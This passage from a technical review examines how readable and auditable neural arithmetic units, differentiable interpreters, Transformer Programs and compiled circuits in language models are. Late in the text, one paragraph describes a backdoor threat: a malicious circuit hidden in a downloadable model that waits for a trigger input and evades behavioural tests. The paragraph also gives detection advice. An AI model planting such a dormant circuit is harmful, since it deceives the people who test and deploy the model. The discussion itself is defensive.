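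Madsen and Johansen used a harder task with 100 inputs. The network had to sum two overlapping stretches of the inputs and then add, subtract or multiply the two totals, which takes two layers of units. Across 100 runs trained on numbers from 1 to 2, an NMU on top of an NAU learned multiplication 98% of the time, and the NALU never did. For both addition and subtraction, the NAU succeeded in every run and the NALU in 14%. When they trained on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2 instead, no design learned multiplication.

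The gate was one of the main causes of failure. When Madsen and Johansen put a NALU-style gate between their own two units, success fell to 62% on multiplication and 37% on addition. The gate seemed to settle on one operation or the other mostly at random, regardless of which one the task required. They dropped it and left the designer to decide where each unit goes. Their units are more reliable partly because the operation is fixed before training. Training can change which inputs an NMU multiplies, but it can't turn the NMU into an adder.

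*The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) describes a unit that applies the same weights to numbers and to their logarithms, then mixes the two results with a learned gate. The unit succeeded in all 900 runs on the benchmark of Mistry and colleagues, across all four operations. However, Curry had frozen the weights at (1, 1) for addition and multiplication and at (1, −1) for subtraction and division, so training only had to choose between two operations. When training also had to find the weights, the unit converged far less often, and in subtraction the gradient of the loss pushed the second weight towards a wrong value.

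Curry also describes a gate getting stuck. On the smallest negative numbers, a mixture of 20% addition and 80% multiplication came close enough to the right products that training stalled there until Curry sharpened the gate. The answers from such a unit would look nearly right, but its gate would not match any single operation.

### Right answers from unreadable weights

Most of these papers measure extrapolation, which means giving correct answers outside the training range. They treat readability, which means that a reader can tell the operation from the trained weights, as a feature of the design. Mistry and colleagues, for instance, call a unit interpretable if someone can set its weights so that the written-out formula holds for all valid inputs. By that definition, a unit is interpretable before training, whatever weights it learns.

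Madsen and Johansen measured how readable the trained weights were. For each successful run, they recorded the worst weight's distance from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the largest possible distance. On the 100-input addition task, this distance averaged 0.00003 for the NAU, 0.23 for the original accumulator and 0.25 for a network of two plain linear layers. The last two met the extrapolation criterion in every run, but their weights could not be read as addition.

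Two stacked layers can give right answers with unreadable weights because an input's contribution can be split across intermediate values. Suppose an input x reaches one intermediate value with weight 0.6 and another with weight 0.4, and the second layer adds the two. The total is 0.6x + 0.4x = x, which is correct for any number, although neither weight means anything alone. A single layer can't split an input this way, because only the weights 1 and 1 give the sum of two independent inputs. Accordingly, in the two-input tests by Mistry and colleagues, the accumulator's successful runs had weights within about 0.00001 of the ideal. Good extrapolation is therefore strong evidence of readable weights in a single unit with no spare inputs, but weak evidence in a stack.

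Readable weights can also be wrong, as when a gate settles firmly on multiplication in an addition task. It is unclear how often the other weights settle on wrong values. Mistry and colleagues suggest that the NALU fails on addition because its weights reach whole values, but the wrong ones. They infer this from the small distances between the weights and the nearest whole values. However, their tables leave that measure blank wherever no run succeeded, so it seems to cover only successful runs. If so, it is not evidence about the weights in failed runs.

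Much of this uncertainty goes away once the network is trained, because an auditor can inspect the weights. If the weights are close to whole numbers and the gate is closed, the auditor can read them and work out in a few minutes how the unit combines its inputs. Feucht and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to work this out for one operation in Llama 3.1 8B. Otherwise, the unit is about as hard to interpret as any other small layer.

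### When another network supplies the inputs

In the benchmarks, the units receive numbers directly. In practice, designers usually place a unit on top of a trained network that reads images or text, and the unit works on whatever values that network outputs. Mistry and colleagues borrow a definition of transparency that requires an intuitive explanation for each input as well as each weight. Their example is force = mass × acceleration. Weights of 1 and 1 show that the unit multiplies its inputs, but not that the inputs are a mass and an acceleration.

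Madsen and Johansen came across this problem when they trained an image network and an NMU together to multiply handwritten digits. They supplied the correct products but did not tell the image network which number each digit stood for. Some networks learned to represent a 9 as 81, which the unit converted back with a weight of 0.1:

0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9

The same trick works for every digit d. If the image network outputs 10d − 9, a unit with weight 0.1 computes 0.1 × (10d − 9) + 0.9 = d, so the products are right for sequences of any length. Madsen and Johansen prevented this by adding a penalty whenever the unit's weight was below 1 and the image network's output was far from 1. Without the penalty, the success rate was similar but the weights were much further from whole numbers.

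In that case the problem is visible in the odd weight of 0.1, but an input can also be wrong when the weights are perfectly readable. If training used only the final products of pairs of digits, an image network could make every digit negative and the answers would still be correct, since (−3) × (−4) = 12. Both of the unit's weights could be exactly 1. Testing with three digits would expose this error, because the product would be negative. Testing the whole network on one image at a time, as Trask and colleagues did when their networks summed digits, checks the image network and the unit only in combination, so a network that represented 9 as 81 and converted it back would pass.

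With text, even the number of quantities is unclear. Trask and colleagues trained a network to turn phrases such as "five hundred and fifteen" into numbers by putting a NALU on top of an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory along. On unseen phrases, its average error was 0.41, compared with 29.4 for the LSTM with an ordinary final layer. Its outputs after successive words look like a running total. For "seven hundred and two", they were 7.0, 699.9, 701.3 and 702.2. That is a plausible account of how the network builds the number, but the NALU's inputs were the LSTM's unlabelled memory values. Mistry and colleagues question whether the NALU was doing arithmetic here at all, since it may also have had to decode the numbers from the memory.

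Other researchers have added NALUs or accumulators to networks that predict vehicle paths, forecast share prices and count cells in microscope images. In the cell-counting study, the units improved generalisation to images with more cells, but Mistry and colleagues say the researchers made no observations about what the units had learned. Mistry and colleagues also list as an open question whether training with such a unit makes the representations in the network below it easier to interpret.

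In another experiment, Trask and colleagues trained a model to evaluate short computer programs, with an LSTM setting the NALU's weights and gate anew at every step. After training on numbers below 100, the model could handle three- and four-digit numbers. An auditor could read the operation at each step, but the rule for choosing it would be somewhere in the LSTM.

The rest of a network may also receive the numbers without going through the arithmetic unit. Trask and colleagues trained an agent to reach a square on a grid at a requested time, and passed the request to the agent's LSTM both directly and through an accumulator. After training on times from 5 to 12, the agent handled requests up to 19, while one without the accumulator got worse beyond 13. For requests above 20, the agent with the accumulator never reached the square. Trask and colleagues suspect that its LSTM was still using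 the direct input to represent numbers in its own way to some degree.

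## Program interpreters that can be trained through

A neural arithmetic unit does one calculation each time a network uses it. An interpreter is a fixed module that does many in a row by reading a program and carrying out its instructions one at a time. Its state consists of a pointer to the next instruction and the values in its memory, often kept on a stack, where instructions work on the top items. A record of these states, called a trace, would be useful to an auditor because it lists every step between question and answer.

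An ordinary interpreter provides no gradient because a network learning which instruction to run can't make a small change from one instruction to another. Designers get around this by letting every stack slot and the pointer hold a probability distribution instead of a single value.

### Running every instruction at once

Suppose the stack holds 3 and 4, and a network gives ADD a probability of 0.7 and MULTIPLY a probability of 0.3. The soft interpreter runs both instructions and weights the results, so the top of the stack holds 7 with weight 0.7 and 12 with weight 0.3. The average is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.5, which neither instruction would produce alone. If the correct answer is 12, giving MULTIPLY slightly more weight slightly reduces the loss, so gradient-based training can shift the network toward MULTIPLY.

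Later steps make the mixture harder to read. Suppose the program now copies the top of the stack and adds the two copies. A real run would give 14 or 24. Soft interpreters usually treat the two copies as independent, so they also pair the 7 in one copy with the 12 in the other. The result is 14 with weight 0.49, 24 with weight 0.09, and 19 with weight 0.42, although no run of the program could end in 19. Likewise, if the pointer is 60% on line 3 and 40% on line 7, the interpreter executes both lines and blends the resulting states.

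To turn a soft run into a program, researchers usually keep the likeliest option at each choice and drop the rest. Here that leaves ADD and 7, and the answer changes if the network was relying on the dropped 30%. Uncertainty also compounds across choices. If each of 120 independent choices has 99% of its weight on one option, the path made up of the likeliest options has only 30% of the total weight (0.99¹²⁰). At 99.99% per choice, it has 98.8%. An auditor can read a trace as a program only when nearly all the choices are close to certain, and even then later layers may use information from the exact weights.

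### Programs with gaps

*Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016) describes a differentiable interpreter for Forth, a simple language that keeps its values on stacks. A person writes ordinary code with gaps, called a program sketch, and small networks learn to fill the gaps from example inputs and outputs.

One sketch describes bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The programmer writes the loops but leaves the comparison to a network, which reads the top two numbers on the stack and either swaps them or does nothing. After training on lists of two or three digits, the program sorted lists of 64 digits perfectly, while a standard sequence network trained on the same lengths got at most 13.6% of positions right. A looser sketch, in which the network also had to learn how to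 rearrange the items, did equally well.

After training on lists of four digits, accuracy on lists of 64 fell to 20.7% with the first sketch and 7.8% with the looser one. Sorting four digits takes 120 machine states, and Bošnjak and colleagues found that training became unstable over so many soft steps. Addition needs fewer steps and was easier to learn. A sketch of the addition method taught in school, with gaps for the new digit and the carry, added 32-digit numbers perfectly after training on single digits.

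These two sketches are close to ideal for an auditor. The gaps in the addition sketch depend only on two digits and a carry, so an auditor could run them on all 200 combinations and check that each choice is definite and correct. Since people wrote the rest of the code, passing this check would show that the program adds numbers of any length correctly, as long as rounding keeps small uncertainties from accumulating. Bošnjak and colleagues rounded memory values to definite ones when they tested sorting and addition. Their plots of the pointer during sorting show it spread over several lines early in training and sharp by the end.

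They also connected the interpreter to an LSTM that reads school word problems, such as one about a florist who has 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more. The sketch leaves gaps for the order of the numbers, the two operations, and whether to swap the operands in between. The system answered 96.0% of 200 test questions correctly, compared with 95.0% for a network that writes out a formula and 98.5% for the same network trained on extra data. A sharp trace would show 50 − 15 + 21, which a reader could easily compare with the question. But the choices that fill the gaps now depend on the LSTM's activations, so nobody can list all their possible inputs, and the trace doesn't show why the LSTM's reading of the question led to subtraction.

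### Gradient descent against discrete search

Researchers can also use a soft interpreter to find whole programs. The designer leaves every instruction open, and gradient descent raises the probability of the right outputs. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared this method with three discrete solvers, which never produce mixtures. The paper's language, also called TerpreT, lets a researcher describe an interpreter once and give the same problem to any of the four methods.

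The twelve tasks ranged from flipping bits on a Turing machine to following a linked list in a simple assembly language. A program-synthesis system called Sketch solved all twelve within four hours each, and the other two solvers each solved eight. Gradient descent solved six at least once, often only after many attempts. With the best settings, it learned to subtract one from a binary number in 25% of runs, but the average over all settings was 2%. It failed on all three Boolean circuits. A logic solver took 1.9 seconds to find one of these, a full adder, which adds three single bits, while all 2,400 runs of gradient descent failed. With five times as many training steps, three of 2,400 runs succeeded.

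Gaunt and colleagues used a simple puzzle to show how training gets stuck. Switches in a ring are each 0 or 1, the first is 0, and every switch must match its neighbours, so the only solution is all zeros. Suppose training has pushed one stretch of switches to 0 and the next stretch to 1, with a single switch between them. If p is the probability that this switch is 1, its part of the loss is

−log(1 − p) − log p

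The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, because moving the switch towards one neighbour moves it away from the other. Training stops with the switch half on and half off, which Gaunt and colleagues call an "uninterpretable point". Plain gradient descent solved every ring of 4 switches, 53% of rings of 8, 14% of rings of 16 and none of 32. With tuning and added noise, it solved some longer rings, but not rings of 128.

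Training succeeded more often when the program was allowed more parts than it needed. In a task that involved building one particular logic gate out of others, allowing three gates and wires instead of two raised the success rate from 36% to 60%. But the resulting program can contain unnecessary parts, which someone then has to remove or read.

An auditor would probably prefer the solvers, whose output is always a real program. Gaunt and colleagues kept studying gradient descent partly because a differentiable interpreter can be trained as part of a larger network.

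### Keeping mixtures out of the trace

Some newer designs run the exact program and use the soft version only to calculate gradients. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes an emulator of the Atari games console that works this way and matches the real machine bit for bit. In the earlier example, such an interpreter would execute ADD and leave 7 on the stack, while the gradients would be calculated as though the stack held the mixture. Every trace therefore records a real run of the program, even halfway through training. But the gradients come from a slightly different computation, so they can steer training in the wrong direction.

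*Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) lets gradients flow only through the numbers in a program. As a result, it is always certain which instruction ran, but gradient descent can't choose between instructions such as ADD and MULTIPLY.

Another option is to push the weights of each choice toward 0 or 1 during training. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns small programs for controlling an agent, reports that rounding the choices after training can cause a loss of performance that further training doesn't repair. It therefore adds a penalty on entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the weights are more evenly spread. The entropy is 0.61 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. Madsen and Johansen penalize fractional weights in arithmetic units for a similar purpose.

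Sharp choices can also help a system generalise. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system that learns its own programming language. Removing the near-discrete sampling from its interpreter reduced success on new combinations of familiar operations to 5%. Removing the sampling only from the part that proposes programs reduced success from 97% to 76%. But sharp choices don't make a learned language readable, because an auditor still has to work out what each instruction does.

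### Printing a whole network as code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrained a whole transformer so that a short procedure can convert it into Python code, rather than putting an interpreter inside a network. They based the constraints on RASP, a language whose programs can be compiled into transformer weights.

In a Transformer Program, each attention head and feed-forward layer writes to its own named variable and reads only a few chosen variables, whereas the layers of an ordinary transformer all add their results to the same list of activations, where they overlap. Attention heads follow rules such as "if the current token is 'a', look for a position marked 'a'". Some heads copy a value from the nearest match, and others count matches. Feed-forward layers read two variables and work as lookup tables. People fix these operations in advance, and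 training determines which variables are read and which rules are used.

The simplest example is a program with two attention heads. Given "a1b2b2a", it should answer 1, the number that followed the earlier "a". One head copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 also holds an "a". The other head finds a number marked with the current letter and copies it. The program got every test sequence right, and a programmer can follow the code in a few minutes.

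Training starts with soft choices and sharpens them by lowering a setting called the temperature, here from 3 to 0.01. Two options weighted 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 would be weighted 0.57 and 0.43 at temperature 3, and 0.9998 and 0.0002 at temperature 0.1. At the end, the procedure keeps the most likely option for each choice and prints the code, which computes exactly what the sharpened network computes. An auditor therefore doesn't need patching experiments to check whether the code is faithful to that network.

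### What the constraints cost

The best programs got over 99% of output positions right on five of seven small tasks with short inputs, such as sorting and checking brackets. They scored 98.4% on a double counting task and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew with longer inputs and more symbols, reaching over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

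The programs performed better on small language tasks. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 at finding names in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size, on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections. Transformer Programs scored slightly lower than standard transformers on one of four text classification tasks and about the same on the others. Part of the name-finding code is easy to follow. For example, it treats a word as more likely to be a place if "at" or "In" comes before it. But the program also sorts words into numbered groups learned in training, and the code shows how it uses each group without showing what the group stands for. One group contains "Australia", "France" and "Spain", while another contains "German", "television" and "newspaper".

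The best programs for the seven tasks, including some standard library code, had 324 to 9,975 lines before automatic pruning and 160 to 892 after. The program for reversing a list had 713 lines after pruning, though a person can write the same procedure in three statements: find the length, subtract the current position, and copy the symbol found there. Friedman and colleagues showed that training, rather than the constraints, limited accuracy on this task. On lists of up to 16 symbols, training from scratch got about 24% of positions right. When they set the attention rules by hand and trained the rest, all three runs got at least 94% right.

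Much of the learned code consists of rules of thumb. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one attention head checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, and finding the digit makes it a little more likely to be chosen. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models, but here anyone can read the rules without running an experiment. It is still hard to tell whether the rules together cover every input.

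### Checking the printed code

Friedman and colleagues scored each output position separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and also scored complete answers. The best program for ranking by frequency got 82.9% of positions right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For adding numbers of one or two digits, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Better training examples and larger networks raised the share of complete addition answers that were right to 76.3%, which is still poor for such small sums.

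Sharpening the choices caused some of the losses. Partway through training, a soft model for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from the same weights got only 14.2%. By the end of training, after the choices had sharpened, the score was 56.1%. The program that scored 14.2% would have misled an auditor trying to understand the soft model, because it performed a different computation.

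On a counting task, one program answered every sampled test correctly, but a solver searching for counterexamples found that it answered six when given seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program counted the 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained, and all five models were then correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. Reading the code helped them work out what to change, but the final check didn't need readable code, since anyone could run an ordinary transformer on the same inputs.

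Longer programs were much harder to understand. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a ranking program should have returned 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the repeated 4 to the last step, which scores each possible answer by adding up weighted variables. Without one of these variables, a count, 3 would have scored 15.89 and 4 would have scored 15.80. The count was correct, but it lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and that of 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4. The code shows which variable caused the mistake, but the weights in the last step are ordinary learned numbers that nobody can read as a rule. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues explained particular mistakes but did not recover its overall method.

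Automatic checking also soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For one counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven, and at length eight it hadn't finished after eight hours.

Long machine-generated code therefore seems clearly easier to check than weights when an auditor wants to know why one answer was wrong, but its advantage is much smaller for checking whether the program is right in general. Friedman and colleagues say that the larger programs are better understood as a collection of readable functions than as a single algorithm.

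### Attempts at shorter or better programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) aims to narrow the performance gap. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of its changes on frequency ranking, average accuracy per position fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. This result covers only one task, and they did not use the original code.

In *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, Menon and Beloglazov gave Transformer Programs a running count of each symbol, computed directly from the input. With longer lists and more symbols, accuracy on the double counting task rose from 50.9% to 98.1%. Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose only from 54.1% to 57.1%, probably because counting is just part of that task. Adding a second counting module sometimes made results worse.

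*Weights to Code* (2026) aims for shorter code by training a constrained transformer and then fitting compact formulas to what its parts have learned. The paper describes its goal as recovering an abstract program, in contrast to the faithful translation of Friedman and colleagues. An abstract program is easier to read, but an auditor has to test whether it matches the network.

The constraints may not always be necessary. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with small transformers trained without them. They rewrote each network as a large RASP program, then intervened on its parts to find a small subprogram sufficient for the task. This often produced simple, readable programs when the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

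## Processors and programs compiled into a model's weights

Friedman and colleagues trained a network under constraints and then converted it into code. A compiler does the reverse, calculating weights that carry out a program someone has already written. An auditor therefore starts with a full specification of what the weights should do.

### From a threshold to an adder

Compiled networks are built largely from units that act as switches. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give a formula for one. Here z is a sum of inputs, θ is a threshold, and relu replaces negative values with zero:

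[z ≥ θ] = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

The left side is 1 if the sum z reaches the threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. To detect a carry in ordinary addition, a compiler sets θ to 10. For 7 + 8, z is 15 and the unit returns relu(6) − relu(5) = 1. For 3 + 4, z is 7 and it returns relu(−2) − relu(−3) = 0. Subtracting ten times the carry from the sum leaves the digit to write down, which is 5 for 7 + 8. In 47 + 38, the next column adds 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the same unit computes AND if the threshold is 2 and OR if it is 1.

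The formula works only for whole numbers. At z = 9.5, the carry switch returns 0.5. Rounding can also break it. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, which represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds 257 to 256. At z = 266, the carry switch would therefore compute 256 − 256 = 0 instead of 257 − 256 = 1. Chawla and Dhiman avoid this by limiting the range of each sum. An auditor therefore has to check the size of every sum as well as the circuit's logic.

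### Programs that use attention

Switches combine numbers at one token's position, but a program that handles text must also move information between positions. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Transformer Programs are based on RASP. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights.

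*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a compiler translates a program into a model's weights. Operations on a single position become feed-forward weights, and operations that collect values from other positions become attention heads. For instance, a program can reverse the word "cat" by numbering the letters 0, 1 and 2 and copying the letter at position 2 − p into position p. The compiler builds a head in which position 0 attends only to position 2, which holds the "t". It also gives every variable its own directions in the activations, at right angles to those of the other variables, so a reader knows where to find each one. Superposition prevents this in a trained network.

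Tracr's transformers only run their programs, and researchers use them mainly as test cases for interpretability tools. Sah points out that Tracr assumes signals keep their size from layer to layer, whereas current language models rescale them constantly. Yixuan Weng and colleagues got closer to a usable language model with Neural Comprehension, which combines compiled networks with a pretrained model. Sah says that adapters trained by gradient descent connect the two. Tracr-Injection, a 2025 method, trains a pretrained model to reproduce a compiled program's behaviour. An auditor can check the compiled program exactly in both cases, but still has to test whether Neural Comprehension's adapters pass on the right inputs and whether a model trained with Tracr-Injection has learned the whole program.

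### An interpreter that prints its own trace

Designers can compile one machine that runs any program it receives as input, instead of compiling each program separately. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) showed how to emulate a computer with a small instruction set by running a 13-layer transformer in a loop. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers and runs programs written in C. Each pass through Loom executes one instruction, and the machine's whole state sits in a single array of fixed size. An auditor could therefore keep a complete record of the machine's state by copying this array after every pass.

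The company Percepta took a different approach in March 2026. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer that contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that programmers can compile C code into. To add 3 and 5, the transformer receives four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, and output. It then prints a trace that gives each result and the change in stack height: 3 (+1), 5 (+1), 8 (−1), output 8, halt.

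A transformer can't edit tokens it has already printed, so this one works out the current state by looking back through its trace. To find the value stored at address i, an attention head scores every earlier address j by

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. For address 5, the entries at addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, and the head reads only the entry with the highest score. Other heads add up the +1s and −1s to get the height of the stack. One line of algebra proves that the lookup is right for every address, and nobody has proved anything like this for the learned circuits in Llama. Precision still limits the lookup, because the highest score is always just 1 above the next. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't store every j² exactly once j reaches 4,097, so an auditor would need to know which number format the system uses.

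Percepta probably compiled the model's weights rather than training them, though its public account is ambiguous. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter" but then mentions the "compilation machinery" that generated its weights. Sah, in a brief summary, points to mixed-integer linear programming, a method of solving for values that satisfy a list of constraints. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* summarises another post by the company about turning programs into weights. If the weights were compiled, an auditor with the compiler could regenerate them and compare the two sets, whereas learned weights would need testing.

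Every step of execution inside the model appears in the trace, which is why Tzamos calls it transparent and external tools opaque. But an ordinary interpreter can also log each step, so external tools need not be opaque. The advantage of Percepta's trace is that the transformer depends on it. The model computes each step only from the program and the tokens printed so far, so changing an entry in the trace would change the steps that read it, whereas a separate log could be wrong without affecting the answer.

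The trace is also very long. The system prints more than 30,000 tokens a second and takes just under three minutes to solve one famously hard Sudoku, which implies about five million tokens. An auditor would do better to check the Sudoku solver's source code. As Tzamos says, if the solver is correct, so is the transformer's execution of it, provided that the interpreter is correct too. The transformer only runs programs, so it can't take the puzzle in English, and it has no learned input mapping that could misread a question.

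### Arithmetic circuits with their own dimensions

Sah's circuits sit inside general language models and share the activations with the model's other computations. Granite represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, with no unused directions. When Sah cleared some directions for a circuit, Granite's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Sah therefore added 1,140 numbers to the list in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuit works in these added dimensions, and no weight inside the layers connects them to the original ones.

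The circuit and the language model are still linked by a common scale. Before each main computation, these models divide the whole list by its root mean square to keep the numbers at a steady size. When the 1,140 added numbers are all zero, the sum of squares stays the same, but the model averages it over 3,700 numbers instead of 2,560. The root mean square falls to √(2560/3700) = 0.83 times its original value, which makes every language activation about 20% too large. Sah cancels this by multiplying those activations by 0.83. Perplexity on one set of documents stayed at 42 with this correction but nearly doubled, to 82, without it. When the circuit is active, its nonzero numbers still affect the common scale slightly.

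The rescaling is also a problem for the circuit, because the factor varies more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. Sah solves this by carrying a reference value of 1 alongside the data. If the circuit holds a 7 and the model shrinks the 7 and the reference 1 to 0.35 and 0.05, their ratio is still 7. Groups of neurons closely approximate this ratio.

Sah gave the circuits the same 1,200 problems as the unmodified host models. The numbers have up to six digits and the products at most seven. The circuit produced the correct digits in 99.17% of problems in Granite and in all of them in Qwen. After ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, the two models solved 42% and 62%.

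Granite also reached 100% when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Sah calculates that rounding can then shift a sum by at most 0.15, too little to flip a carry. In bfloat16, the worst case is 1.43, enough to flip one. Compressing the circuit's weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, caused errors of up to 37. A circuit that passed an audit can therefore fail after someone converts the model to a smaller format, so the auditor has to check the copy that people will run.

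The printed answers were less accurate than the circuit. Under a stricter test that rejected numbers with stray decimals, Granite scored 90.75% and Qwen 99.5%. The host model takes over after the circuit emits its last digit, and Granite sometimes adds a decimal point and another digit, printing something like 28188.5 when the circuit had correctly produced 28188. This happened more often when the prompt was only a sum (87% correct) than when the sum was part of a sentence (98.25%).

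### What the separation gives an auditor

The circuits should also stay off when there is nothing to calculate. Sah ran them on 11,134 texts outside their scope, including 5,000 passages from real collections and thousands of near misses such as dates, web addresses, computer code and sums with too many digits. No circuit activated, though the true rate on similar text could still be as high as about one in 3,700. An earlier version had failed this kind of test, activating on all 50 prompts that put a dollar sign before the sum. Because people designed the activation conditions, an auditor can read them and doesn't have to rely on samples alone.

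In the trials, an inactive circuit changed the model's output scores by exactly zero. This should let an auditor tell, for each answer, whether the circuit or the host model produced it. The distinction matters because the user sees a number either way, and the circuits stay off for some valid sums. For example, neither circuit activates on "888+-25=" because of how the models split the two signs into tokens. The host model then answers on its own, and Granite's answers are usually wrong.

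The separation also makes the circuit easy to find and remove. In Granite, the circuit has 1.33 million non-zero weights, or 0.036% of the model, all in known places. An auditor can delete it to restore the original model, or test the circuit without the language layers.

The circuit doesn't help with the steps before the calculation. It responds to a written sum such as "324 * 87 =", so in a word problem the host model has to write the right sum first. Exact arithmetic raised accuracy on 1,319 school word problems by only about one percentage point, from 73.2% to 74.2% for Granite and from 75.6% to 76.4% for Qwen. Either most of the remaining mistakes come from setting up the problem, or the models often write sums in a form that the circuit doesn't recognise.

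Sah warns that someone could add a malicious circuit to a freely downloadable model and have it wait for a particular input. Because the circuit is separate from the rest of the model, it would leave the outputs unchanged until that input arrived, so behavioural tests and perplexity measurements would not reliably reveal it. The same separation makes the circuit easy to find in the weights. Sah recommends comparing the dimensions of the model's layers with the official ones, searching the weights for isolated blocks and extreme values, and checking the files' cryptographic fingerprints.

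### A processor in front of a chat model

In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (2026) compiled a whole processor into Qwen 3.5 4B. The processor follows RISC-V, a standard design for real chips, and can run programs written in C and MicroPython. It occupies 11 layers in front of Qwen's own.

The processor keeps its memory in Gated DeltaNet layers, a type of layer that Qwen uses to carry a running record of the text. The record is a table, and for each token the layer updates it roughly as follows:

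new row = old row + β × (new value − old row)

In a trained network, β is usually between 0 and 1 and each update touches many rows, so old and new information blend. A compiler can set β to 1 and select a single row, which makes the table work like ordinary computer memory. If that row holds a 7 and the processor writes a 9, the row becomes 7 + 1 × (9 − 7) = 9 and the others don't change. With β at 0.5, the row would become 8. An auditor still has to read the table from the model's internals, because its contents don't appear in the text.

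OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V test suite, which chip designers also use. An auditor can therefore check the module itself with existing tools. On several sets of 40 arithmetic questions, Qwenputer scored between 97.5% (one wrong answer) and 100%, about the same as the unmodified Qwen with an external Python interpreter (95% to 100%). If the processor calculated correctly, the error occurred when Qwen wrote the request or used the result.

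A Korean post on a PyTorch forum, *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), explains how Qwen's layers communicate with the processor's layers. Qwen writes a request for a calculation in the format it learned for calling external tools, and the processor's layers write the reply. The operands therefore appear in the text, where a reader can compare them with the question. But the system also needs a separate driver program, which loads the processor's basic software and hides the trace from Qwen's layers. An audit has to include this driver because it controls what each set of layers receives, even though Agrawal stresses that the calculation uses no external tool or runtime.

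### Exact but unexplained

A processor can run any program that fits in its memory, including another neural network. QwenPU, a version of Qwenputer with added hardware for lists of numbers, runs a story-writing network called stories260K, which has about 260,000 learned weights. Chawla and Dhiman report that this uses about 53,000 tokens of the host model per token of story, or about 25,000 per character.

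Reading the trace for a single letter would take about seven hours at one step per second, and a story of 300 characters would take 7.5 million steps. The trace is complete, and an auditor could verify any part of it. But most of it consists of multiplying and adding learned weights, so reading all of it wouldn't explain why the story is about a dog.

To avoid this overhead, Chawla and Dhiman compiled a story generator directly into layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it produces one character per token. They first trained a small network whose neurons are all switches like those described above. It reads the last 16 characters and the results of eight memory lookups, and passes them through layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 256 switches to score 64 possible next characters. They then converted the trained network's weights to whole numbers and compiled them into Qwen.

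All of the compiled generator's arithmetic is exact. In tests, it produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version of the network, in runs of 300 characters. Chawla and Dhiman say this is not exhaustive verification. The randomness that keeps stories from repeating themselves comes from a fixed table, so anyone can reproduce a story letter for letter.

The memory lookups are easy to understand. Each one takes the last few letters and retrieves the character that followed them the previous time they appeared. After "Barnab", for example, the network can retrieve the "y" from an earlier "Barnaby". Different letter sequences sometimes share a storage slot, so a lookup can return the wrong character, but an auditor can trace that error too.

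The rest of the generator consists of 5.7 million learned weights that nobody has explained. An auditor can see that a certain switch adds up 24 small numbers, one for each recent character or lookup, and turns on when the total reaches its threshold, but can't see from this what the switch contributes to the story. Producing one character takes about 1.26 million operations on such weights. The generator is a fixed module in the sense that the host's training doesn't change it, but its function came from training on children's stories. Compiling it made the calculation reproducible but did not explain what the network had learned.

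The two systems show that exact execution helps an auditor only to the extent that the program itself can be understood. When Percepta's interpreter adds 3 and 5, each step in the trace has a meaning that people assigned in advance. QwenPU's instructions also have assigned meanings, but when it runs stories260K, they operate on weights that don't.

The selector in Chawla and Dhiman's system is also learned. The host classifies each message as a story request or not. In a test, it recognised all 30 story requests but also sent 4 of 30 other messages to the generator, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

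### Weights written by language models

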